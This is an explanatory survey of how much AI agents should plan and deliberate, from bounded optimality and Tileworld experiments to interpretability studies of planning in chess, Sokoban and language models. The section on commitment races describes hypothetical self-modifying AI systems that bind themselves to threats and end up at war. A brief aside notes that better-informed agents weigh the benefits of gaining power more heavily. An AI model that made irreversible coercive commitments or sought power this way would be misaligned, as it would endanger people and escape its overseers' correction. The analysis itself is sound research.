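Bounded optimality ends the regress for the agent, which simply runs its program. The choice of program passes to a designer or a training process, whose time and computing power are also limited. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe software that faces this problem when it chooses a learning algorithm and its settings for a new set of data. It usually has to train a model with each candidate to find out how good it is, so it has time to try only some of them. One such tool, auto-sklearn, starts with candidates that did well on earlier data. Another, ML-Plan, decides when to stop looking for new candidates and re-examine the most promising ones. Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that existing tools make these choices in a provably optimal way.

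The move to programs does have a practical advantage, because a designer can work on a program before the letters start arriving, and that work helps every time the machine uses the program. Weeks of design can be worthwhile for a sorting machine that handles millions of letters, even though they would not be for a single letter.

However, the program can perform poorly if the designer's assumptions about the environment are wrong. Suppose the designer of the two-network machine expected letters at random times, but they come exactly every 7 seconds. The machine runs the fast network first, so the slow one never finishes, and the machine sorts 60% of letters correctly. Running only the slow network would have given 90%. The same problem arises if the utility function leaves out something the designer cares about.

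Training can replace some of these assumptions with data. Russell and Subramanian considered a sorting machine that learns both its networks and its estimates of how good they are. If every network is within $\epsilon$ of the best one that takes the same time, and every estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the resulting program scores at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$ less than a bounded-optimal one. With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. But the guarantee holds only if future letters are like those in the training data. They note that an agent that learns may change the situations it meets later. They also note that if its program is too small, there may be no stable best version, so it would have to keep rewriting itself.

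### Learning which computations to do

An agent can also learn from practice how to choose its computations, and researchers have since trained language models to decide when to plan. Callaway and colleagues developed a general method of this kind, of which their program for predicting one of two outcomes was the simplest case. It estimates the value of a computation $c$ as

$$w_1 \text{VOI}_1 + w_2 \text{VPI} + w_3 \text{VPI}_{\text{sub}} - w_4\, \text{cost}(c)$$

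$\text{VOI}_1$ is the computation's one-step value before costs, and $\text{VPI}$ is the value of perfect information. The new term, $\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}$, is the benefit of knowing everything relevant to the options the computation is about. The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth, $w_4$, is at least 1 to allow for the cost of later computations. As in the prediction task, the program finds good weights by trial and error on practice problems.

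On a task where an agent could simulate up to five options before choosing one, Callaway and colleagues' method scored 0.654, or 99.1% of the optimum. The one-step rule scored 0.60. A standard neural-network method scored 0.58, although it was trained on more than 200,000 problems and theirs on 10,000.

They also tested it on planning, using branching paths where the agent could give up some reward to uncover the reward at each point. On paths two or three steps long, it reached 98.4% of the optimum. On longer paths, finding the optimum would have taken more than six hours, so they could only compare it with other approximations. Across all lengths, it averaged 0.392 per step, compared with 0.307 for the one-step rule.

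These scores don't include the time the agent spends choosing its computations. Callaway and colleagues counted that time in an imagined emergency, where an official has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. She has one supercomputer, and each simulation of the damage to a city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The penalty is 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits hard. The learned rule chose each simulation in a few milliseconds. Even when the researchers assumed 3.6 seconds per choice, all the choices together used up the time of at most one simulation, and the official still made better decisions than if she had divided the simulations evenly between the cities.

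The regress does little harm here because choosing a simulation takes so much less computation than running one. The comparison leaves out the time it took to train the rule, which is reasonable if officials use the rule for many storms but not if they use it once. The rule was trained on problems with 20 cities, so it still worked after some change in the size of the problem, though the simulated storms followed the same assumptions as in training.

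The method also requires an exact description of the resources each computation uses and how it may change the agent's beliefs. The time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, so for large problems the estimates themselves may take too long to compute.

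## How far ahead to plan and when to reconsider

The official deciding which cities to evacuate could trust her simulations, and nobody was trying to influence her decision. Most agents plan with an inaccurate model of the world, and the world may change before they finish. They may be unable to undo some of their actions, and a rival may act while they are still thinking. Each of these conditions affects how far ahead an agent should plan and how long it should think.

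### Planning with a faulty model

To plan, an agent needs a model that predicts what each action would lead to. If the model is accurate, the agent gets the best results by planning over the whole period it cares about, and the computation required is its only reason to plan less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when the agent has estimated its model from limited data, planning less far ahead can give better results even with unlimited computing power.

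The agent planned with a smaller discount factor $\gamma$ than the one used to judge its results, which shortened its planning horizon. The horizon is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so a $\gamma$ of 0.99 means about 100 steps and 0.6 means two or three.

A long horizon can hurt because it lets errors in the model mislead the agent in more ways. Someone who has driven each street in a new city twice can compare thousands of routes across town, but the route that looks fastest probably includes streets where she happened to meet no traffic. Statisticians call this overfitting. If $\gamma$ is 0, the agent takes the largest immediate reward in every state, so (barring ties) only one policy can be best, whatever the model predicts. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could be best under some model. With 10 states and 2 actions, Jiang and colleagues' result implies that the number eventually reaches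 at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

They also proved a limit on how much the agent can lose. The planning loss is the gap between the value of the best policy and that of the agent's policy, in the real world and from the starting state where the gap is largest. Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and has seen the result of each action in each state $n$ times. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its planning loss is at most

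$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is the discount factor used to measure success, and $\gamma$ is the one the agent plans with. $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at that $\gamma$.

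The formula is easier to read in terms of horizons. If $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, $H_{\text{eval}} = 1/(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})$ and $e$ stands for the square root, the limit is

$$R_{\max}\left(H_{\text{eval}} - H + 2H^2e\right)$$

The part $H_{\text{eval}} - H$ is the loss from shortsightedness, which shrinks as the agent looks further ahead. Errors in the model add $2H^2e$, which grows with the square of the horizon. Suppose success depends on 20 steps, $R_{\max}$ is 1 and $e$ is 0.05. Planning over all 20 steps gives a limit of 40, while planning over 5 gives 17.5, the lowest possible if we treat $e$ as fixed. With four times as much data, $e$ halves and the best horizon doubles to 10 steps.

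These limits are very loose. The agent could never lose more than 20 in this example, so a guarantee that it will lose at most 17.5 adds little. The formula shows which way the best horizon moves, but experiments are needed to show how much it matters.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, and judged success with a $\gamma$ of 0.99. The agent estimated its model from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. For each amount of data, they tried eleven values of $\gamma$ for planning. The best value rose with more data, but averaged less than 0.65 even with the most. Horizons this short may suit these problems unusually well. Each action could lead to any of five of the ten states, so the effects of a choice probably faded within a few steps, whereas a wrong turn in a maze can matter for much longer.

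The agent can estimate a good horizon from its own data. Jiang and colleagues had it make plans from two thirds of the data, using various values of $\gamma$, and test them on a model built from the remaining third. Choosing the value whose plans tested best came close to the performance of the best fixed value for every amount of data.

They found a similar pattern when the agent had an exact model but too little computing power to search it fully. In RockSample, a standard test problem in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks, the agent chose each action by simulating possible futures. Looking a moderate number of steps ahead always worked best, and that number rose as the agent ran 5,000, 20,000 and then 100,000 simulations. More computing power can therefore lengthen the best horizon even if the agent learns nothing new about the world. An agent with a poor model or few simulations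 has some reason to neglect distant benefits, including those of gaining power, but that reason weakens as its model improves or it runs more simulations.

Recent programs that learn their own models also do best with moderate horizons. *HaM-World* (2026) reports a test that varied only the horizon on four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the program's usual setting, although planning took more than three times as long. The program observes the real situation and replans after every action, so it doesn't need accurate predictions 20 steps ahead.

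A program can also adjust its horizon as it learns. *Theoretically Guaranteed Policy Improvement Distilled from Model-Based Planning* (2023) describes one that lengthened its horizon from 2 steps to 12 as its model of a simulated one-legged robot improved. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state, based on how much error the model accumulates around that state.

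Like Simon's chess player, the planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes up for a short horizon. It does this by adding a learned estimate of long-term value to the rewards in its plan. In one test, looking 5 steps ahead worked much better than looking 1 step ahead, but looking 9 steps ahead eventually did no better than looking 5.

Looking further ahead may stop helping, even with perfect information. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines an "effective planning horizon" as the point beyond which knowing more of the future no longer raises profit. If the best schedule leaves the battery empty on Tuesday night whatever happens later, Wednesday's prices can't affect what the operator should do on Monday.

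### Sticking to a plan while the world changes

A plan can also go out of date. An agent that never reconsiders will carry on with plans that no longer make sense, but one that reconsiders after every change will spend its time thinking instead of acting. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman gave an account of intentions that bears on this problem. He treated them as parts of larger, unfinished plans, which guide the agent's later reasoning.

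Someone who has decided to attend a meeting at one o'clock no longer has to weigh everything she could do at that time. She only has to work out how to get there, she can ignore invitations that clash, and she can assume in her other plans that she will be there. She can also leave details open, so if she intends to buy a book on the way, she can decide in the shop which card to pay with.

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned this account into a design for machines. When the agent thinks of an option or notices a new one, a filter checks whether it fits the agent's existing plans. The agent considers options that fit and ignores the rest, unless they meet an override condition, such as a large saving. The filter must take much less computation than deliberation to be useful, so it may sometimes pass options that clash with the agent's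 plans or block ones that don't.

Their example is a robot, Rosie, that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off with a new screen tube to fix a faulty display. On arrival, it finds that someone has turned the contrast down, so it reconsiders and turns the contrast up, which saves an expensive tube. In another case, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable. It correctly decides that repair is slightly better than replacement, but weighing the two takes more time than the better choice is worth. In a third case, a slightly different spare tube is lying nearby, and Rosie ignores it and fits the one it brought. This is a mistake if the spare is better and the comparison would have been easy, but not if comparing them would have kept Rosie from more important work.

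A designer can't prevent all such mistakes. To deliberate only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change of plan, Rosie would have to know the result beforehand, and then it could change the plan without deliberating. If the designer makes Rosie less ready to reconsider, Rosie will waste less time deliberating but miss more opportunities.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested how strongly an agent should stick to its plans. They used a simple version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by filling them. They compared bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider often, and found that commitment to plans could improve an agent's results.

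In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complicated Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and scored more for matching tiles to holes. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. Its advantage was greatest at intermediate rates. In a slow world, few new options come up and the agent has enough time to consider them. As change speeds up, saving time by ignoring options helps more, but eventually the agent can complete so few tasks that missing a good one hurts its score. Beyond a certain point, strengthening the commitment further made no difference.

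Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, also varied the time needed to make a new plan, from 0 to 1, 2 or 4 time steps. Their bold agent never replanned before finishing a plan, while their cautious agent replanned before every move. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in worlds that changed slowly and the cautious agent did better in worlds that changed quickly. As planning time increased, the cautious agent's performance fell most.

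The bold agent did better when planning took no time, which is odd because an agent that replans well can always keep its old plan. This probably happened because the agents chose holes badly. They always headed for the nearest one, and a cautious agent following that rule may keep changing direction.

Schut and Wooldridge's third agent decided for itself when to reconsider, using a version of Russell and Wefald's value of computation. It divided the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes likely to have appeared since it last deliberated, and reconsidered if its chosen hole was farther away than the result. For example, if the average distance was 10 squares and two new holes had probably appeared, it reconsidered when its chosen hole was more than 5 squares away. When planning took no time, this agent did better than the other two at every rate of change. When a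 plan took 4 steps, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

Schut and Wooldridge gave the agent this rule and the rate at which holes appeared, and proposed that a later version learn the rate from experience. They also found that the agent reconsidered more often when planning took longer, which they explained by the changes that could happen while it planned. But the Tileworld rule has no term for the time spent planning, so the result doesn't show that agents in general should reconsider more when planning takes longer. Designers of language-model agents must also decide how often an agent should replan.

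### Actions that can't be undone

How much to think before acting also depends on whether the agent can reverse the action. Suppose a baker is considering a second shop in a new town, where the only suitable premises come with a ten-year lease that she can't end early. If the town likes her bread, she will make $100,000, and if it doesn't, she will lose $80,000. She thinks these equally likely. She could first run a market stall for a month, which would cost $5,000 and show her whether the bread sells. Her decision tree looks like this:

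- Sign the lease now: average gain $10,000
  - The town likes her bread (1/2): gain $100,000
  - The town doesn't like it (1/2): lose $80,000
- Run the stall first: average gain $45,000
  - The bread sells (1/2): sign the lease and gain $95,000 after the cost of the stall
  - The bread doesn't sell (1/2): walk away and lose $5,000
- Stay out of the town: no gain or loss

She should start with the stall, because she can close it and use what she has learned. This is true even if the month's sales are misleading one time in five. A good month would then make her 80% sure that the town likes her bread, and starting with the stall would gain her $27,000 on average. She should try the stall before she signs, since she can't use the information afterward.

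Now suppose she can't run a stall but could settle the question by studying the town from home. Without studying, the best she can do is sign at once, for an average gain of $10,000. If she studies first, she will sign only if the town likes her bread, for an average gain of $50,000 before the cost of the study. Studying is therefore worth up to $40,000. If the lease let her leave after a month with a total loss of $5,000, signing at once would gain her an average of $47,500, and studying would be worth at most $2,500. She should therefore think much longer before signing a lease she can't end than before signing one she can leave after a month.

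Waiting can also be irreversible, because another baker might take the premises while she runs her stall. With these figures, she should still start with the stall unless the chance of losing the premises is more than 70%.

### Rivals who may commit first

The other baker would gain only the premises, but a rival may also commit to something to change what others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver sees the other throw her steering wheel out of the window, he has to swerve or crash. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents in such situations may rush to commit before they have thought enough.

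He is concerned with agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. They will make a threat if they expect the victim to give in, and give in to a credible threat if resisting looks worse. When two such agents divide something valuable, each would like to make a demand the other has to accept. They would do better if both learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing early.

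Suppose that winning at Chicken is worth 1, losing is worth −1, a crash is worth −10, and both drivers swerving is worth 0. Each driver can commit by throwing out her steering wheel without looking at the other car, or wait to see what the other does. If both wait, they both swerve. If a driver thinks the other will commit without looking with probability $p$, her expected payoff is $1 - 11p$ from doing the same and $-p$ from waiting, so she does better to commit whenever $p$ is below 10%. If both drivers reason this way, they may both commit and crash.

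When an agent decides alone, information it can get without using any resources can't make its best decision worse on average. Such information can hurt an agent in a commitment race. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who is known to watch the other car can be made to swerve by a rival who commits first to driving straight. Kokotajlo points out that who is "first" depends on whether an agent learns of the other's commitment before making its own, not strictly on clock time. An agent could therefore lose by working out too early what its rival will do.

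These commitments differ from Bratman's. A person who plans to attend a meeting saves herself further thought and can still change her mind, whereas throwing out a steering wheel works only because the driver can't undo it.

Kokotajlo worries mainly about advanced AI systems that can change their own code. He imagines two that think briefly about bargaining and then modify themselves to punish anyone who makes unfair demands, but they define fairness slightly differently. If their definitions commit one to demanding 60% of something and the other to demanding 50%, neither can accept the other's terms. When they meet years later, they go to war, although each meant only to protect itself.

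One objection is that an AI capable enough to be dangerous would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the incentive to commit applies from the start, so a system may commit before it is wise enough to do so safely. Another objection is that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, partly because someone who gives in to a bully gets a reputation that invites more bullying. Kokotajlo answers that AI systems could make threats more credible and destructive by changing their code, and that reputation might restrain them less. He adds that people do make such threats, especially where there is no effective government.

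An agent could also resolve never to give in to threats. This would remove a rival's reason to make them, but only if the rival learned of the resolution before committing itself, so the race to commit first would start earlier. Agents could instead agree that commitments take effect only after a waiting period, during which everyone can see them and withdraw their own. The drivers would then have time to notice that they were about to crash. But they would need to agree to the waiting period before either committed, and they might then compete to be the last to withdraw.

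*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an agent can avoid being influenced by its rival if it doesn't simulate the rival until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might keep a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

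So far, the case for commitment races rests on arguments and imagined examples, and Kokotajlo himself wasn't certain that they would be a big problem. A race requires agents that can bind themselves and let others know they have done so. A driver who throws out her steering wheel gains no advantage if the other driver doesn't see it, and she can no longer swerve.

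## Trained networks that plan without writing a plan

The agents in Tileworld plan because a programmer wrote them a planning procedure, which anyone can read. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good. Nobody writes a planning procedure into the network, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether it plans and how far ahead.

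An action can also depend on planning done earlier. A chess player who plays a memorised opening, for example, relies on planning that other people did before the game instead of working out the moves at the board.

### How training stores the results of search

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, shows how the results of planning can end up in a policy. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a neural network that processes a position once and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. A search program uses these outputs to simulate many lines of play, and at each point it takes the move with the highest score. The score is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far, plus a bonus that is larger for moves with a higher $p_a$ and shrinks each time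 the search tries the move. After 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, the program chooses its move based on how often the search tried each one.

The program learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here $z$ is 1 if the player went on to win and −1 if not, and $\pi_a$ is the probability that the search gave to move $a$. The first part makes $v$ a better forecast of the winner, and the rest pulls the network's probabilities towards those of the search.

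Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move captures a group of stones and tries it in 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations. Training then moves the network's probability from 10% towards 75%. In similar positions later, the network gives the move a higher probability before any search, so the search starts from a better guess. Researchers call this process distillation. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) formalises it as training a fast program to match the output of a slow program that uses the fast one as a part.

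Silver and colleagues measured how strong AlphaGo Zero's network was without search. They used the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of games. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. When the network just played its most probable move, it was rated 3,055. At those ratings, the network alone should win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program, so searching during the game still made an enormous difference. But the network alone was only 89 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that did search and beat the European champion in 2015.

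Training can therefore store much of what a search finds, but the ratings don't show in what form. The network may have learned to recognise good shapes on the board, or it may look ahead internally while it processes a position.

### Reading a plan and changing it

To find out whether a network plans, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They can train a probe, a simple program that predicts some fact from the activations, such as the move the network will make two turns later. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, although the series takes no planning. Researchers therefore also intervene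 by changing the activations and checking whether the network acts differently.

An intervention can show that a network uses a representation of the future, but the network may represent only the future it is heading for. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching, which it defines as generating several possible plans, evaluating their likely results and choosing the best.

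### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, combines a network with a search, as AlphaGo Zero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network processes each position in a single pass through 15 layers, and still plays at a rating above 2,600 on Lichess. Some of its skill comes from search, because it learned from the searches of an earlier version.

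Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that are hard to judge by pattern alone, so they used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a smaller one didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to take it, and then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network only has to output the knight move, but if it finds that move by looking ahead, its activations should also contain information about the rook's move, and changing that information should affect its choice.

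The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test one square at a time. For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly in a way that greatly affected this network's choice of move but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the changed board into the network's run on the original board. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the follow-up move would land (h4 in the example), the average effect was like cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, the most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect like a cut from 50% to 37%.

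They also found a part of the network that often carries information from the follow-up move's square to the first move's square. This part has 4,096 connections between pairs of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing only the connection from the follow-up move's square to the first move's square cut the right move's probability from, say, 50% to 18% or less. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

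A probe predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The interventions suggest that the network probably uses the follow-up move when choosing its current one, which the probe alone could not show. Changing the stored information about a later move changed the network's output for the current move.

Jenner and colleagues tested only the best line in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares it with other lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varied greatly between positions. A network may also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats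 Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and attributes these failures to learned preferences that override its look-ahead.

### Planning and stalling in Sokoban

A network can learn to plan without imitating a search algorithm. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a network for such games that has no built-in planning procedure and learns only from rewards. The most studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

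Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. They trained probes to read from the network which way it would later push a box from each square. Together, these readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

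To test whether the network follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They changed the activations so that the short route's squares read as "never" and the start of the long route read as the way to go. With this change in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases where they redirected the player and 80.6% where they redirected a box. Random changes of similar size worked in about 28% and 4% of cases. These results show that the network acts on the information the probes pick up, and that this information doesn't merely correlate with its later moves.

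Taufeeque and colleagues used harder levels, and their probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they changed the network's activations to send a box in a different direction, the box went that way in 49% of cases on average. In 82.5% of cases, they could send the box in at least one new direction that didn't obviously ruin the level. After they stopped interfering, the network usually went back to a better plan.

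They also gave the network extra time by showing it the same board for several steps before it could move. Six such steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, but with more than 16 the benefit fell slightly. During the wait, the plan that the probe read from the activations became longer and more accurate. The network could solve some levels only with extra time. Without it, the network tended to push the first box in those levels onto a target about four steps too early. Bush and colleagues found that the benefit from extra time appeared at about the same point in training as the readable plans.

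The network had even learned to gain time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points with each step. On a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast of the network's later moves, its plans scored 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at similar times in other games. They then improved about 60% faster per step than usual. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. In Russell and Wefald's terms, the network was giving up points for more computation when its plan was poor and a mistake would be final. It learned to do this in training without being given a formula for the value of computation.

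Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found no sign that the network compares plans by giving each a value and choosing the highest, though they had low confidence in this result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then traced how the network builds a route, and identified 59 sets of activations that store routes. Erasing what these sets carried from one step to the next reduced the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 sets.

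The network extends routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and a route that runs into a wall weakens along its length. If two routes would push the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between two such routes, both stayed active. So the network chooses between alternatives, though in a simple way. It favors short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, apparently without calculating how long each route is.

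### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but a model can also plan in its activations without writing anything down. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

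Lindsey and colleagues broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that often stand for a single recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. They then activated either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. After a line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

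The intervention shows that the model uses the planned word to compose the rest of the line, which no probe could have shown. The model also had more than one candidate word ready, though it's unclear how it chose between them. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some of the features.

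Studies from 2026 found much less planning of this kind in most of the open models they tested. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a line that ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, the next line rhymed with the new word in up to 63% of cases, though this figure is rough because it comes from only five pairs of lines. In every other model, the change had almost no effect. Those models get the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they need it, so the probe's success alone would have wrongly suggested that they plan the rhyme at the line break.

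Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a coming word has two effects. It must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning, and to choose earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" before "accountant". Among the Qwen-3 models whose features they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, did this reliably. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made it less likely to write "an", and strengthening such features in models that had wrongly chosen "a" made "an" much more likely.

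In rhyming couplets, researchers could make the larger models switch to a different rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. These models planned the rhyme in advance but showed little sign of planning the rest of the line to fit it.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion weights. According to Ma and Rui, the study found that most of these models also keep the information at the last word of the first line. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether remembering what to rhyme with counts as a plan. All the open models in these studies are far less capable than the best current systems. Since Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, larger models may well plan more.

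### What little visible thinking does and doesn't imply

The outputs of these networks show no deliberation. Leela's network gives a move after one pass, and Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the next line. A system can therefore plan even if it answers at once and writes out no reasoning.

Written reasoning can also make a model appear to plan more than it does. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model trained to play noughts and crosses and to write out what will happen after its move. On a board with one nought and six empty squares, the model wrote that there were two noughts and one empty square, but it still chose an optimal move. It probably did not find the move by reasoning from the position it described.

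A harder case is a program that plays millions of rounds of a strategy game and learns to gather wood at the start of each one. Suppose gathering loses it 5 points immediately but gains it 20 points 300 steps later, when it needs the wood to build a wall. If training uses a discount factor of 0.999, those 20 points are worth about 14.8 at the start, so the later gain from the wall leads training to favour gathering. With a factor of 0.99, they are worth only about 1, so training discourages it.

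The trained program may still never represent the wall when it gathers wood. It may have a rule that amounts to "gather at the start", which training strengthened because games that began this way scored better. In that case its planning horizon is zero, even though training took hundreds of steps into account. Or it may plan the wall each time, which would produce the same behavior in ordinary games.

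To tell whether the program is looking ahead or following a habit, researchers could put it in a game that ends after 50 steps, where the wood is useless. If it gathers wood anyway, it is probably following a habit. If it doesn't, it may have looked ahead, or it may have played short games in training and learned a separate habit for them. Researchers would then have to look for a representation of the wall and change it, as Bush and colleagues did with routes, to see whether the program still gathered wood.

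The difference matters most in situations unlike those in training. A program with only the habit would keep gathering wood in the ways that training rewarded, even where wood was useless. A program that planned could stop in that case, but it could also find ways of getting wood that never came up in training, such as taking it from an ally.

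## How much language-model agents plan, and how well they judge it

Researchers would have to look inside the wood-gathering program to find out whether it plans. A language-model agent is easier to study because it can write its plan down before it acts, although it may also plan without writing anything. The agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that calls it. The program sends the model a description of the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs an action, such as opening a web page or running a test. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and prompts the model for the next action. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the agent reaches its step limit.

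A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and does roughly the same amount of computation for each one. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning before an action therefore takes far more computation than writing the action immediately, and the model can build on what it has already written. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model does while it answers or acts.

An agent can reason before every action, or write a plan once and follow it for many steps. It can also draft several possible actions and take the most common one, or pass its finished work to a second model for criticism. Users can often influence how much an agent reasons. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, has an effort setting that raises or lowers the average amount of reasoning. The model still determines how much it writes at each step.

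*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens written by Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of November 2026, so a plan of 1,000 tokens costs 4 cents. For double the price, the model writes 2.5 times as fast. If the plan would normally take 20 seconds, the faster service saves 12 seconds for another 4 cents, which makes sense for a user whose waiting time is worth more than $12 an hour.

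### Planning at every step, sometimes or never

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, apply the idea of the value of computation to these agents. At each step, the agent either keeps its current plan or writes a new one. The planning advantage is the additional reward it can expect from writing a new one:

$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = E\left[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\right]$$

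Here $c_t$ is everything the agent has in front of it at step $t$, $p_{t-1}$ is its old plan, $p_t$ is the new one and $V$ is the reward it can expect from then on. The average is over the plans it might write. The agent should plan only if the advantage is greater than the cost, which has three parts:

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

Replanning uses tokens, delays action and can do harm by making an agent change plans too often, as when it walks halfway to one goal, turns round for another and then turns back. Suppose an agent expects to earn 3 more points with its old plan and 3.4 with a new one. If the tokens count as a loss of 0.1 points and the delay does no harm, it should write the new plan as long as the harm from changing plans is less than 0.3 points.

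Paglieri and colleagues model the instability cost as $k f (1 - Q)$, where $f$ is how often the agent plans, $Q$ is the average quality of its plans and $k$ is a constant. For any fixed $Q$ below 1, this cost is four times as high when the agent plans at every step as when it plans at every fourth step. They don't measure the cost directly. It also overlaps with the planning advantage, which is already negative if the new plan is likely to be worse than the old one.

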